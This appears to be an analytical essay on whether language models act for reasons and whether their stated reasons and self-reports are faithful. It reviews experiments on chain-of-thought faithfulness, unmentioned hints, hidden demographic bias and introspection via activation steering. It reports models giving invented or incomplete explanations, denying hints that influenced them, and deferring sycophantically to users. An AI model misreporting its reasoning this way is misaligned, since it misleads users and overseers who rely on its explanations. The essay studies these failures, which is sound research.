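Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current models are arguably weakly reasons-responsive, a standard that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). An agent meets this standard if the mechanism that produces its action could, in at least one alternative situation, recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. The agent need not be very intelligent or always choose the best action.

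Sekatskaya's evidence is that developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, goals that often conflict. Someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel faces the same difficulty, and no exact rule will resolve it. Sekatskaya argues that a model must keep track of its users' reasons to manage such cases, and asks why it could not then respond to its own. This doesn't directly follow, because a system could keep track of what other people want without wanting anything itself.

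Without steering, Qwen3-4B declined the request for "Baby Shark" because it could only set the volume. Suppose we test the model by adding a tool that plays songs. If it then uses the tool, there is a situation in which it acts differently when it has sufficient reason to. The model calls suitable tools in response to other requests, so it would probably pass.

However, a thermostat also acts differently when the room warms up. It is supposed to fail the standard because it doesn't recognise a reason, but it is hard to say what recognition adds. Recognition may involve responding to a wide range of considerations. The thermostat responds only to temperature, while a model might also hold off playing the song if the user mentioned a sleeping baby, then play it on learning that the baby was at her grandmother's.

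Keshet considers this kind of standard and replies that models respond to statistical patterns without recognising reasons as reasons. But Keshet gives no test that would distinguish responding to patterns from recognising reasons in a system that responded appropriately to a wide enough range of considerations. Sarma holds that outside observers can establish that a system lacks the capacity for agency, but never that it has it. If so, no evidence could settle the question in favour of a model, or of another person.

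Even if a model passes, weak responsiveness does not establish much. Fischer and Ravizza themselves required more for moral responsibility, including that the agent recognise reasons in an understandable pattern and that the mechanism be the agent's own.

Their standard concerns the mechanism that actually produced the action, so interpretability research can help apply it. Researchers could steer Qwen3-4B towards calling a tool, keeping the steering strength constant while varying the available tools. If the model called whatever tool was there, even a useless one, the steered mechanism would not be responsive to reasons, even if the ordinary mechanism was. This would be evidence that the model had no reason on that occasion, but not that it never has one.

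### Whose reasons they would be

If there are reasons, they must belong to something. One candidate is the network, but the same weights can be used in many conversations at once. Keshet points out that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another. This is a serious inconsistency if the network is the agent, but it may only be a disagreement between two speakers if each conversation has its own agent.

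In his lecture *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to what he calls quasi-agents, which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks these are best understood as virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not as abstract models or pieces of hardware.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider a similar candidate, the virtual instance. They argue that attention carries information forward from token to token in a way that resembles the connections between a person's thoughts. They also take seriously the possibility that the mind is a character. Researchers have found directions in activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, and a character may occupy a region of activation space.

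As *This Is So Claude!* (2026) explains, Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a character within one virtual instance from a character that the same model plays in many. They regard the evidence as preliminary. The choice between these candidates affects what the experiments are about:

| Whose reasons they are | Asking 500 questions, each in a new conversation | Steering the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The network's | Tests one subject 500 times | Changes what that subject answers |
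| A single conversation's | Tests 500 subjects once each | Compares two subjects that were identical until the push |
| A character's, within one conversation | Tests 500 subjects once each | May replace one character with another |
| A character's, across conversations | Tests one subject 500 times, if the character stays the same | May replace one character with another |

If each conversation is a separate subject, a probe built from hundreds of questions reveals a tendency in a population, much as the stockings study did. These subjects are far more alike than any group of shoppers, so the tendency is better evidence about each of them. Running a prompt again would mean asking a different subject, but one that was identical to the first until the researchers intervened, which is enough to find out what difference a consideration made.

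Steering raises a harder problem if the reasons belong to a character, because strong enough steering might move the activations out of the region that makes up the original character. The character that declined would then be different from the one that set the volume to 100 and cited the user's supposed wish, so the invented reason would not be evidence about the original character's reasons. Researchers could check for this by tracking the directions that correspond to character traits while they steer.

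The same directions could help interpret the hinted cosine problem. If a sycophantic character gave the user's answer of 4 because the user had suggested it, the suggestion could be that character's reason, though not the one it stated. If the network deferred to users no matter which character it was playing, the deference would explain the answer without belonging to any particular character. Whether a process counts as subpersonal also depends on which candidate is taken to be the agent, since a process in the network may not be part of the character's thinking.

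The choice of candidate also affects whether a self-explanation is about the speaker. On the virtual-instance view, changing the model ends the instance, even if the user sees one continuous conversation. If a service switches models after an answer and the user then asks, "Why did you say that?", the new model can read the earlier text and may explain it correctly, but it would be explaining another speaker's answer.

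## Whether an early answer shows that the stated reasons played no part

The undermining argument must show that if the answer was fixed before the model wrote its reasons, those reasons did not help produce it. Text written after the answer was fixed can't have helped produce it, but the considerations the text cites usually existed before the text did. For example, an applicant's income is in the prompt, so it could have helped produce the answer before the model wrote anything about it.

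*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early study that cut models' reasoning short, makes a similar point. Writing the reasoning before the answer doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer. Reasoning can also be faithful when it comes after the conclusion.

### Four causal structures

Suppose a model assesses loan applications from prompts that contain facts it may cite, such as the applicant's income, and cues it may not, such as the applicant's name. Reading the prompt puts the model into an early internal state, which may already lean towards a decision. The model then writes its reasoning, and after that it decides. Each stage can affect every later one, and the prompt and the early state can affect the decision without passing through the written reasoning.

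Sometimes a model reaches its answer through the reasoning it writes. For example, it may have no leaning either way when it finishes reading a loan application. While writing, it works out that the repayments would take 60 per cent of the applicant's income, and it refuses the loan because of that figure.

In a common-cause structure, the low income produces both an early leaning towards refusal and the text that mentions the income. The decision follows from the leaning. The text comes later, and the model would have refused without it. But the stated reason is true, since the model refused because the income was low. The leaning may also have prompted the model to write about income, just as the woman's decision to leave the party prompted her to give the host an explanation. The stated reason is still true if it is what produced the leaning.

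The early answer can also produce the text and lead the model to invent support for that answer. For example, the model might lean towards refusal for some other reason, then write that the applicant has missed payments, although the application records none. The best-documented example is the hinted cosine problem, in which Claude worked backwards from the answer the user had suggested.

A cue that the model doesn't mention may produce the answer. For example, a model may reject an application because of the applicant's name but give low income as the reason. Everything it writes about the applicant may be true, even though the income made no difference to the decision.

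The undermining argument is correct for invented support and unmentioned cues, but not for common causes. A probe could read "refuse" before the text begins in any of these three cases, so that reading doesn't show which one applies.

### Telling the structures apart

Researchers can distinguish the structures by changing one thing at a time and comparing how often the model refuses. Let $P(x, t)$ be the proportion of refusals when the prompt is $x$ and the reasoning is $t$. Let $x'$ be the same application with a higher income, and $t'$ the reasoning that the model writes about it. Then

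$$\text{effect of the text} = P(x, t) - P(x, t')$$

$$\text{effect of the cited income} = P(x, t) - P(x', t')$$

To measure the effect of the text, researchers keep the original application and swap in the reasoning that the model wrote for the higher income. To measure the effect of the income, they change the income in the application and let the model write its own reasoning. They can measure the effect of the name the same way.

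A probe can also measure the early effect of the income. If $E(x)$ is the proportion of cases in which the probe reads "refuse" at the end of the prompt, this effect is $E(x) - E(x')$. It can't have come through the model's text, because the model hasn't written any yet.

Researchers can also alter only the early state, using the cleaner steering experiment described earlier, where the steering stops before the model begins to write. They would compare refusal rates with and without steering. Even a well-run experiment could miss an early decision, because the model can look back at the application and form the same leaning again.

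The table gives the result to expect from each test.

| Structure | Replace the text | Change the cited fact | Change the name | Alter the early state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text produces the answer | Decision changes | Decision changes, but the early reading may not | Little change | Little change |
| The income produces both the early answer and the text | Little change | Early reading and decision both change | Little change | Decision changes |
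| The early answer leads the text to invent support | Little change | Little change | Depends on what produced the early answer | Decision changes, and the text cites different facts |
| The name produces the answer | Depends on whether the name works through the text | Little change | Decision changes | Decision changes if the name works early |

All these comparisons need controls. Models usually write with some randomness, so a few refusals would become approvals on a second run with the same input. Researchers should subtract that number from the number that change after an edit. They should also try an edit of similar size that ought not to matter, such as a different house number.

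### A hundred loan refusals

The figures in this example are invented. A model refuses 100 applications and cites low income every time. A probe reads "refuse" in all 100 cases before the model writes anything. When researchers run the same applications again, the model refuses all of them, so there is no random variation to subtract.

In Case A, raising the income reverses 70 of the 100 decisions and 68 of the 100 early readings. Replacing the text reverses only 5 decisions, and changing the name reverses 2. This is a common-cause structure, provided that the reversed readings and reversed decisions mostly belong to the same applications. The text comes late and rarely affects the decision, but low income was the model's reason for about 70 of the refusals. Someone who had only the probe readings and the text replacements might have concluded that the stated reason was not the model's reason.

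It is still unclear whether income played a part in the other 30 refusals. Some of those applicants may also have had large debts, and the model may have treated either problem as enough to refuse them. Raising the income would then not change the answer, even if the model had taken income into account. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which evaluates explanations of denied requests, notes that no single factor is necessary when several independent reasons are each sufficient. Researchers can check for this by clearing the debts first and then raising the income.

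In Case B, raising the income reverses 4 decisions and changing the name reverses 60. In at least 56 of those 60, the model refused a well-paid applicant with the original name and accepted a poorly paid one with the new name. Low income was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for refusal in these cases, so it wasn't a second sufficient reason hidden by the name, and the stated reason is false. Researchers would have to try many names to find out whether the model was responding to sex, ethnicity or something else.

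Suppose that replacing the text in Case B also reversed 50 decisions. The name would then affect decisions largely through the text, by leading the model to describe any income as too low, much as Frank's bias led him to think that Arno typed faster. An applicant who reads "low income" in a letter will wrongly assume that the actual figure counted, although one could still say that the model refused because it judged the income inadequate, whatever led it to that judgement.

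In a mixed case, raising the income reverses 60 refusals, changing the name reverses 35, and 25 applications belong to both groups. The model would have accepted those 25 if either the income had been higher or the name had been different. Low income is a true but incomplete reason for these refusals. An applicant told to come back with a higher income would get good advice, but wouldn't learn that applicants with other names can be accepted with less. Another 35 refusals depend on the income but not the name, so the tests find nothing missing from the stated reason. In 10 others, only the name makes a difference, which counts against the stated reason.

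### Tests that change only the text

Removing or replacing the text can show that it is idle, but not whether its reasons are false. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose three tests of this kind. They remove the reasoning, paraphrase it, or replace it with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task. For the first test, they calculate a score for how necessary the reasoning is:

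$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}}}{-(\log p_{\text{with}} + \log p_{\text{without}})}$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ and $p_{\text{without}}$ are the probabilities the model assigns to its original answer with and without the reasoning. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the model needs the reasoning, and one near 0 that it doesn't. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.91. But a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 still gives a score of 0.82, although the model would almost always give the same answer either way. The differences in probability, 0.8 and 0.009, are easier to interpret.

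To check their measures, Liu and colleagues trained a model to write out correct reasoning for problems whose prompts already gave the answer. They describe post hoc rationalisation as reasoning that is irrelevant to the true reasoning process. This description fits a model that copies the answer from the prompt, but the necessity score would also be low in Case A, where the stated reason would be true.

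A model may also ignore replacement text because it detects a flaw in it. *Post-hoc reasoning in chain of thought* gives the example of a capable model that receives flawed reasoning about a very easy question. The model will probably still answer correctly, which is usually what we want, but a strict test would count this as unfaithful.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens instead of the words, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from a matched control replacement. In some cases the reasoning tokens had almost no effect of their own, even though the text was plausible. Models tuned for reasoning tended to depend on their text more than larger models without such tuning did. When the text has no effect, it can't be producing the answer, but the other three structures are still possible.

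*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) provides a more direct sign of a common cause. It examined internal features that contribute to both the model's reasoning and its prediction of the answer. When the model reasoned first, these shared features had on average 88 per cent of the effect of all the features that predicted the answer. They had a similar effect when the model answered directly. We would expect this if the same considerations led to the answer either way. However, a shared feature might represent the answer itself or an unmentioned cue, rather than the consideration given in the text.

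Reasoning that doesn't change the answer does not appear to be a good sign of false reasons, because the two tend to occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they already had a strong belief about the question, and that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when their belief was weak. A model with a strong belief doesn't need to write out its reasons to reach the answer, but it may still have good ones to report.

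### Hints that the model does not mention

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment, described earlier, in which the correct option was always in the same position. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported the low rates, cited earlier, at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a planted answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes research in which reasoning models even denied seeing hints that had influenced them.

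These experiments are good evidence that an unmentioned hint influenced the model's answer, because the answer changed when the researchers added the hint. But the stated reasons may have contributed too, as in the mixed loan case.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that omitting a hint often shows only that an explanation is incomplete. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with three kinds of hint, each pointing to an answer that the model had not originally chosen. One was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another put the answer in the prompt's metadata, and a third marked it with black squares. In at least 80 per cent of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning did not mention the hint.

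Zaman and Srivastava then measured how much of each hint's influence passed through the text. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint added and $t_h$ the reasoning that the model writes in response. If $P$ now stands for the probability of the hinted answer, the average effects are

$$\text{direct effect} = P(x_h, t) - P(x, t)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P(x, t_h) - P(x, t)$$

To measure the direct effect, the model is given the hint along with reasoning it wrote without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, the model is given no hint, only the reasoning it wrote when it had the hint. Both measurements used only reasoning that did not mention the hint.

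With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every small model and task, so the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning it. The metadata hint, which gives the answer away, mostly affected the answer directly. The black squares mostly worked through the text, which suggests that the text helped produce the answer even though it did not mention them. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

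Zaman and Srivastava conclude that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself make a text unfaithful. They are right that such text can still influence the answer, but it can mislead readers even when it does. For example, a model may argue for an option because black squares marked it, and that argument may lead the model to choose the option. A reader who sees only the argument won't know that the squares prompted it.

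They also generated many replies to each question, to see whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. Among 16 replies that adopted the professor's answer, the probability that Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once was close to 0.9. For the other small models it stayed below 0.5, and extra replies hardly raised the probability of a mention for the other two hints. This suggests that some omissions are due to chance, but a user normally sees only one reply. The counts are rough because they rely on a model to judge whether a text mentioned the hint. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones.

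### The same answer to opposite questions

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for a similar problem in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where only one answer could be yes, and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tendency to say yes or no to questions of that type.

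GPT-4o-mini gave unfaithful answers to 13.49 per cent of the question pairs, DeepSeek-R1 to 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a limited amount of reasoning, to 0.04 per cent. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, since the two are in different hemispheres. When the question was reversed, it usually answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" had no useful meaning for places on different continents. Other models gave different release dates for the same film, depending on which date supported the answer.

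In these cases, a leaning towards yes or no seems to have produced both the answer and an invented argument for it. Probes could partly detect this leaning before the reasoning began, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not established the direction of causation. The wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then lead to the answer, in which case the text or the recalled fact would help determine the answer. Researchers could test this by correcting the release date in the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the model then changed its answer, the date affected the answer. If it found another argument for the same answer, the leaning probably came first.

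### Unmentioned influences on decisions about people

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real counterpart to the loan example. It tested seven models on loan, hiring and university admissions decisions. A language model suggested attributes that might matter, then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one attribute. The researchers measured the difference in acceptance rates between the versions. When the decision changed, they checked whether the tested model's reasoning cited the attribute.

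Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and gave a high debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision had changed.

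The hidden effects on loan decisions ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. These are net differences among all applications, so they can't be compared directly with the 60 reversals among the refusals in Case B. But effects this small suggest that the attribute usually tipped close decisions rather than replacing the financial facts. That would make the debt ratio a true but incomplete reason, as in the mixed case. Researchers would have to change the ratio as well to confirm this.

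The study counted an attribute as mentioned even if the model dismissed it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often discussed applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it described them as irrelevant. A model that denied a real influence on its decision would pass this check, though its explanation would be worse than one that left the influence out.

### Changing the consideration that the model cites

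Reading activations has so far been a poor substitute for changing the prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes and other unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. They then asked another model to predict which edits would change a behaviour, and giving it any of three tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions. The tools often identified both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the feature caused the behaviour.

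In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), researchers tested models that decide whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers altered the patient's record so that the conditions the model had given as its reasons no longer held. GPT-4.1 then reversed 65.0 per cent of its rejections, GPT-5 reversed 59.5 per cent, and a matching system called LLMMatch reversed 48.9 per cent.

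Roughly half to two-thirds of these rejections therefore seem to have depended on the stated reasons, taken together. When two stated reasons are each enough for a rejection, changing only one leaves the rejection in place. Changing all the cited conditions at once avoids this problem. The rejections that remained show that the explanations were a poor guide to what would make a patient eligible. They don't prove that the stated reasons played no part, because the model may have left out another reason that was enough by itself.

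Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, added stricter controls. Rastogi had small open models choose among several candidates, such as films or people, each with a short profile. Rastogi then asked each model which candidate it had ruled out and what was missing from that profile, added the missing fact, and asked the original question again. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B said it had ruled out a film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving the date of death, the model chose that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

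In the main comparison of 387 such items with three models, adding the named fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence. When only one of the two sentences moved the choice to the rejected candidate, that sentence was the named fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 8.3). The models gave these reasons after choosing, so this is evidence that a reason given late can be true. But the effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or with the original three when they had six options.

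In the strongest result, an irrelevant control sentence changed the choice more often when it was added to the profile the model had complained about than when it was added to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. Some of the apparent effect of a stated reason may therefore come from drawing attention to a rejected candidate. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were also wrong, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Rastogi could not repair these profiles by adding the fact, so the test covers only accurate complaints.

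Instead of editing one stated reason at a time, Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, varied all the considerations over hundreds of choices. In one task, a model had to choose between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking them. It then named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni estimated the weight of each attribute from the model's earlier choices, using the equation

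$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, $d_f$ is its advantage on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute. The product $\beta_f d_f$ measures how much the attribute contributed to a particular choice.

Across eight model settings and three subjects, the equation predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. The model named the attribute with the largest estimated contribution in 61.0 per cent of cases. When Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models almost never named the irrelevant attribute. If another attribute had a larger estimated contribution than the one the model named, that counts against the claim that the stated reason mattered most, but it doesn't make the stated reason false.

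## Whether a model can report what moved it

A model can name the right reason without any access to what happened inside it. In Freedman and Toni's drug task, a model that always said "efficacy" would be right whenever efficacy mattered most to its choice, and so would a stranger who knew what people usually look for in a drug. A report counts as introspection only if it depends on the state it describes. In this task, that means the model would have said "safety" if safety had mattered most.

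### How people know their own reasons

Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds, and each account suggests something different to look for in a model. On inner-access accounts, introspection is something like perception, and a person can detect her own beliefs and intentions in a way nobody else can. To introspect in this sense, a model would need a path inside the network from a state to the words describing it.

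Peter Carruthers denies that people detect their beliefs and intentions like this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises his view that people understand themselves using the same ability they use to read other people's minds. They interpret their own behaviour and sensory cues, and they make the same kinds of mistakes they make about others. A woman who notices herself checking her watch at a party may conclude that she wants to leave. A model would do something similar if it read its earlier answer and worked out why someone might have given it.

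Moran argues that people often explain why they believe something by deciding what supports it. A model that did this would consider the question again instead of examining how it reached its earlier answer. Its explanation would be accurate if the same considerations had led to that answer, but not if the answer came from something it wouldn't accept as a reason on reflection, such as a user's hint.

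People may use more than one of these methods. Šekrst and Geld describe a choice-blindness experiment in which Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface. People's reports drew on both internal evidence of their decision and outside feedback, and misleading feedback influenced them more when the internal evidence was weak. Ericsson and Simon had earlier distinguished reporting what one is attending to from explaining why one did something, which takes further inference. Fox and colleagues' review of 94 studies supports this distinction. Thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but asking people to explain their thinking was associated with changes in performance. A model, too, might report some of its states well and still explain its answers badly.

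### Four requirements

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four requirements for a report to demonstrate introspective awareness. Two of them are that the report be accurate and that it be grounded, which means that it would have been different if the state it describes had been different. A model that says it is a transformer is right, but it may say so only because it was trained to, in which case the report is not grounded.

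The state must also affect the report internally, not through text the model has already written. If researchers steer a model to keep returning to a topic, it may report this after a few sentences, but anyone else reading those sentences could report it too.

Lindsey's last requirement is that the model represent the state as its own before describing it. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while pushing its activations towards the word "love". The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the push makes the next word "love". The report is accurate and grounded, and the influence is internal, but the model did not recognise the state as its own before producing the word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that any model meets this requirement.

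### Carrying the one

Claude said that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but it had combined an estimate with a last-digit calculation. Its account is inaccurate, and it also appears to be ungrounded. A model that did carry the one would presumably have given the same description, so the description doesn't show which method a model used.

Whether Claude also gave a false reason depends on what the user wanted to know. Describing how to carry the one is a false answer to "How did you get 95?", because Claude didn't carry the one, but it is a sound proof if the user meant "Why is it 95?" Part of the proof may be close to what moved Claude. The last digit of a sum depends on the last digits of the numbers being added, so Claude's answer could have ended in 5 partly because 6 and 9 make 15.

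Changing the numbers wouldn't reveal the false part of Claude's description. If the user replaces 59 with 53, there is nothing to carry, but any working method of addition gives the correct answer, 89. Someone who believed the description would predict Claude's correct answers and might only go wrong about its mistakes. For 36 + 59, a child who forgets to carry writes 85, while a model with a poor estimate of the sum's size might just as easily write 105.

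The cosine that Claude claimed to have calculated is a worse case than the addition. The calculation was the only support Claude offered for the figure, so if it never took place, no reason for the figure remains. In the addition case, Claude's account of its method is false, but there is still a good reason for the answer.

### Planting a thought

To test whether reports depend on internal states, Lindsey planted states in Claude models and asked about them. Lindsey first recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words:

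$$v_{\text{bread}} = a(\text{bread}) - \text{average of } a(\text{other words})$$

In a separate conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added $v_{\text{bread}}$ or the direction for one of 49 other words while the model processed the question and replied. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and correctly identified the concept.

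Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. When nothing was injected, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. In one odd failure, with "ocean" injected, the model said it detected nothing and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

Lindsey injected the same directions during unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and it didn't say yes any more often, which suggests that the injections hadn't just made it more inclined to say yes. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought in order to talk about the concept, so Lindsey tried a prompt that invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it had detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18 per cent.

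The model did much worse when Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that condition, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Even the successful trials support only the claim that Claude detected the concept and named it. Claude often added that the thought felt intrusive or artificial, but the experiment could not confirm those descriptions.

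### A word the model did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model about its own answers. Users can write part of Claude's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that. It usually replied that the word was an accident.

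Lindsey then repeated the exchange but injected the direction for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model now called the word an accident less often. Injecting the direction for a different word did not have this effect, nor did injecting the one for "bread" later, while the model was processing the question about what it had meant. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared.

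This counts against the idea that the model only reconsidered which word suited the sentence, since the written sentence was the same in both versions. But it doesn't show that the model consulted an intention. Lindsey points out that the model could have used anything from an early representation of the sentence to a late representation of the word it was about to say.

The models also made up explanations for why "bread" had come to mind. In one case the model backed away from its explanation as bizarre, and in another it confidently gave a plausible one. The claim to have meant the word depended on an internal state, though a planted one, but the reason given for the word needed only to sound sensible. The experiment resembles choice blindness in this respect, except that Johansson and colleagues left people's original preferences alone and swapped the photograph, while Lindsey altered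 the model's record of what it had been about to say.

### Replications, and a possible mechanism

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the same kind of detection in open models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B, and traces how it works. The researchers injected 500 different concepts and found features, soon after the injection layer, that respond to many different disturbances. These features suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "No". Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, so a model could detect an injected concept without being able to name it.

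The simplest rival explanation was that some concepts happen to lie along a single direction that makes Gemma answer "yes". To test this, the researchers took concepts that Gemma usually detected and replaced their component along the most likely candidate for that direction with the component from a concept it usually missed. Detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent. Keeping that component and replacing everything else reduced detection almost as much, to 44.4 per cent. In nearly a quarter of the tests on pairs of detectable concepts, Gemma detected a push in either of two opposite directions, which a single direction can't explain.

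The ability to detect injected thoughts depends on training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, the open model OLMo 3.1 32B claimed to detect an injected thought more often when there was none than when there was one. The next stage trained the model on pairs of replies to favour the better one in each. After that stage, its detection rate was 9.8 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate. Scrambling the pairs removed nearly all the benefit.

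Training may also hide a model's ability to report its internal states. The researchers removed the direction that encodes refusals in Gemma, because models learn to deny having thoughts much as they learn to refuse requests. At a moderate injection strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot access that state.

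It is less clear that this mechanism could help a model report its reasons. It seems to detect activations that don't fit the context. When a model flags an iPhone at Iwo Jima as an anachronism, the date of the battle does fit the context, so the mechanism may not detect the date even though it determined the answer.

### Reporting what one has learned to value

Plunkett and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to having a model report its reasons. According to Lindsey, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their reports.

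Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have guessed them from common sense. Someone who says they chose a flat for its low rent may just be repeating what people usually care about, but that can't be true of a model that has learned to give an odd amount of weight to ceiling height and says so. The model also hadn't seen its choices, so it can't have inferred the weights from its own behaviour, as Carruthers's account might suggest it did.

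But a model could know what it generally values without knowing what moved a particular choice. Training might have taught the models to give weight to ceiling height and, separately, to say that they do. Lindsey gives a possible parallel in Claude, where the mechanism that judges whether a name is familiar seems to operate separately from those that retrieve facts about the person. If a hint in the prompt overrode the learned weights on one occasion, a model with this kind of self-knowledge would still report those weights and be wrong about that choice. Researchers could check this by adding such hints to some of the choices and asking the models about each choice.

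Comparing a model with outside observers also gives weaker evidence of introspection than the same comparison does for people. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour were more accurate than other models trained to predict that behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models generally predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. A model could therefore have this advantage without examining how it made its choices.

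### Reports that follow expectations

Other experiments have changed what a model could be expected to say without changing its situation. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four models try to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error. The models had to rate their strain from 1 to 7 with every action.

In some runs, the models could use a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state" and relieving strain. It only returned a message. In other runs, they had a different tool in its place, which only reported that the system was working. No model completed the task in any of the 80 runs. The table gives the average change in the rating from one action to the next when a model used each tool.

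| Model | After the "reset" tool | After the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The tool's description alone produced the effect. Szeider also told the models to rate only their progress and to ignore any mention of strain or resets. Gemini and Grok still reported relief, while Claude stopped using the tool. The evidence against GPT-5.1 is weaker because its ratings were low to begin with and the difference between the two tools was not statistically significant.

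Szeider concludes that such ratings don't reliably show how a task is going, which seems right. They may still be accurate introspection, because the experiment kept the task the same but not necessarily the model's internal state. Reading about a reset may have changed something in the model that the rating then reflected, just as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. To find out, researchers would need to measure that state without relying on the ratings.

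Explanations can follow expectations too. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short texts to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and the most confident. After Lee told it the right answers, it mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. That diagnosis may well be correct, since the models tended to take the teenager's formal style for an adult's. But by then the model had seen its guesses and the answers, and any reader could have drawn the same conclusion from them. With only three texts, the study can't show how common this is.

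Training also affects what a model says about itself. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires to 206 open models. In 62 of the 67 models they compared before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, this training increased claims of warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. In an earlier group of 41 models, those least likely to claim distress endorsed it more than twice as strongly when answering as a typical person. These questions were about feelings, but training could shape stated reasons in the same way. If people who rate replies prefer "because the evidence supports it" to "because you seemed to want that answer", a model may learn to give the first explanation whichever one is true.

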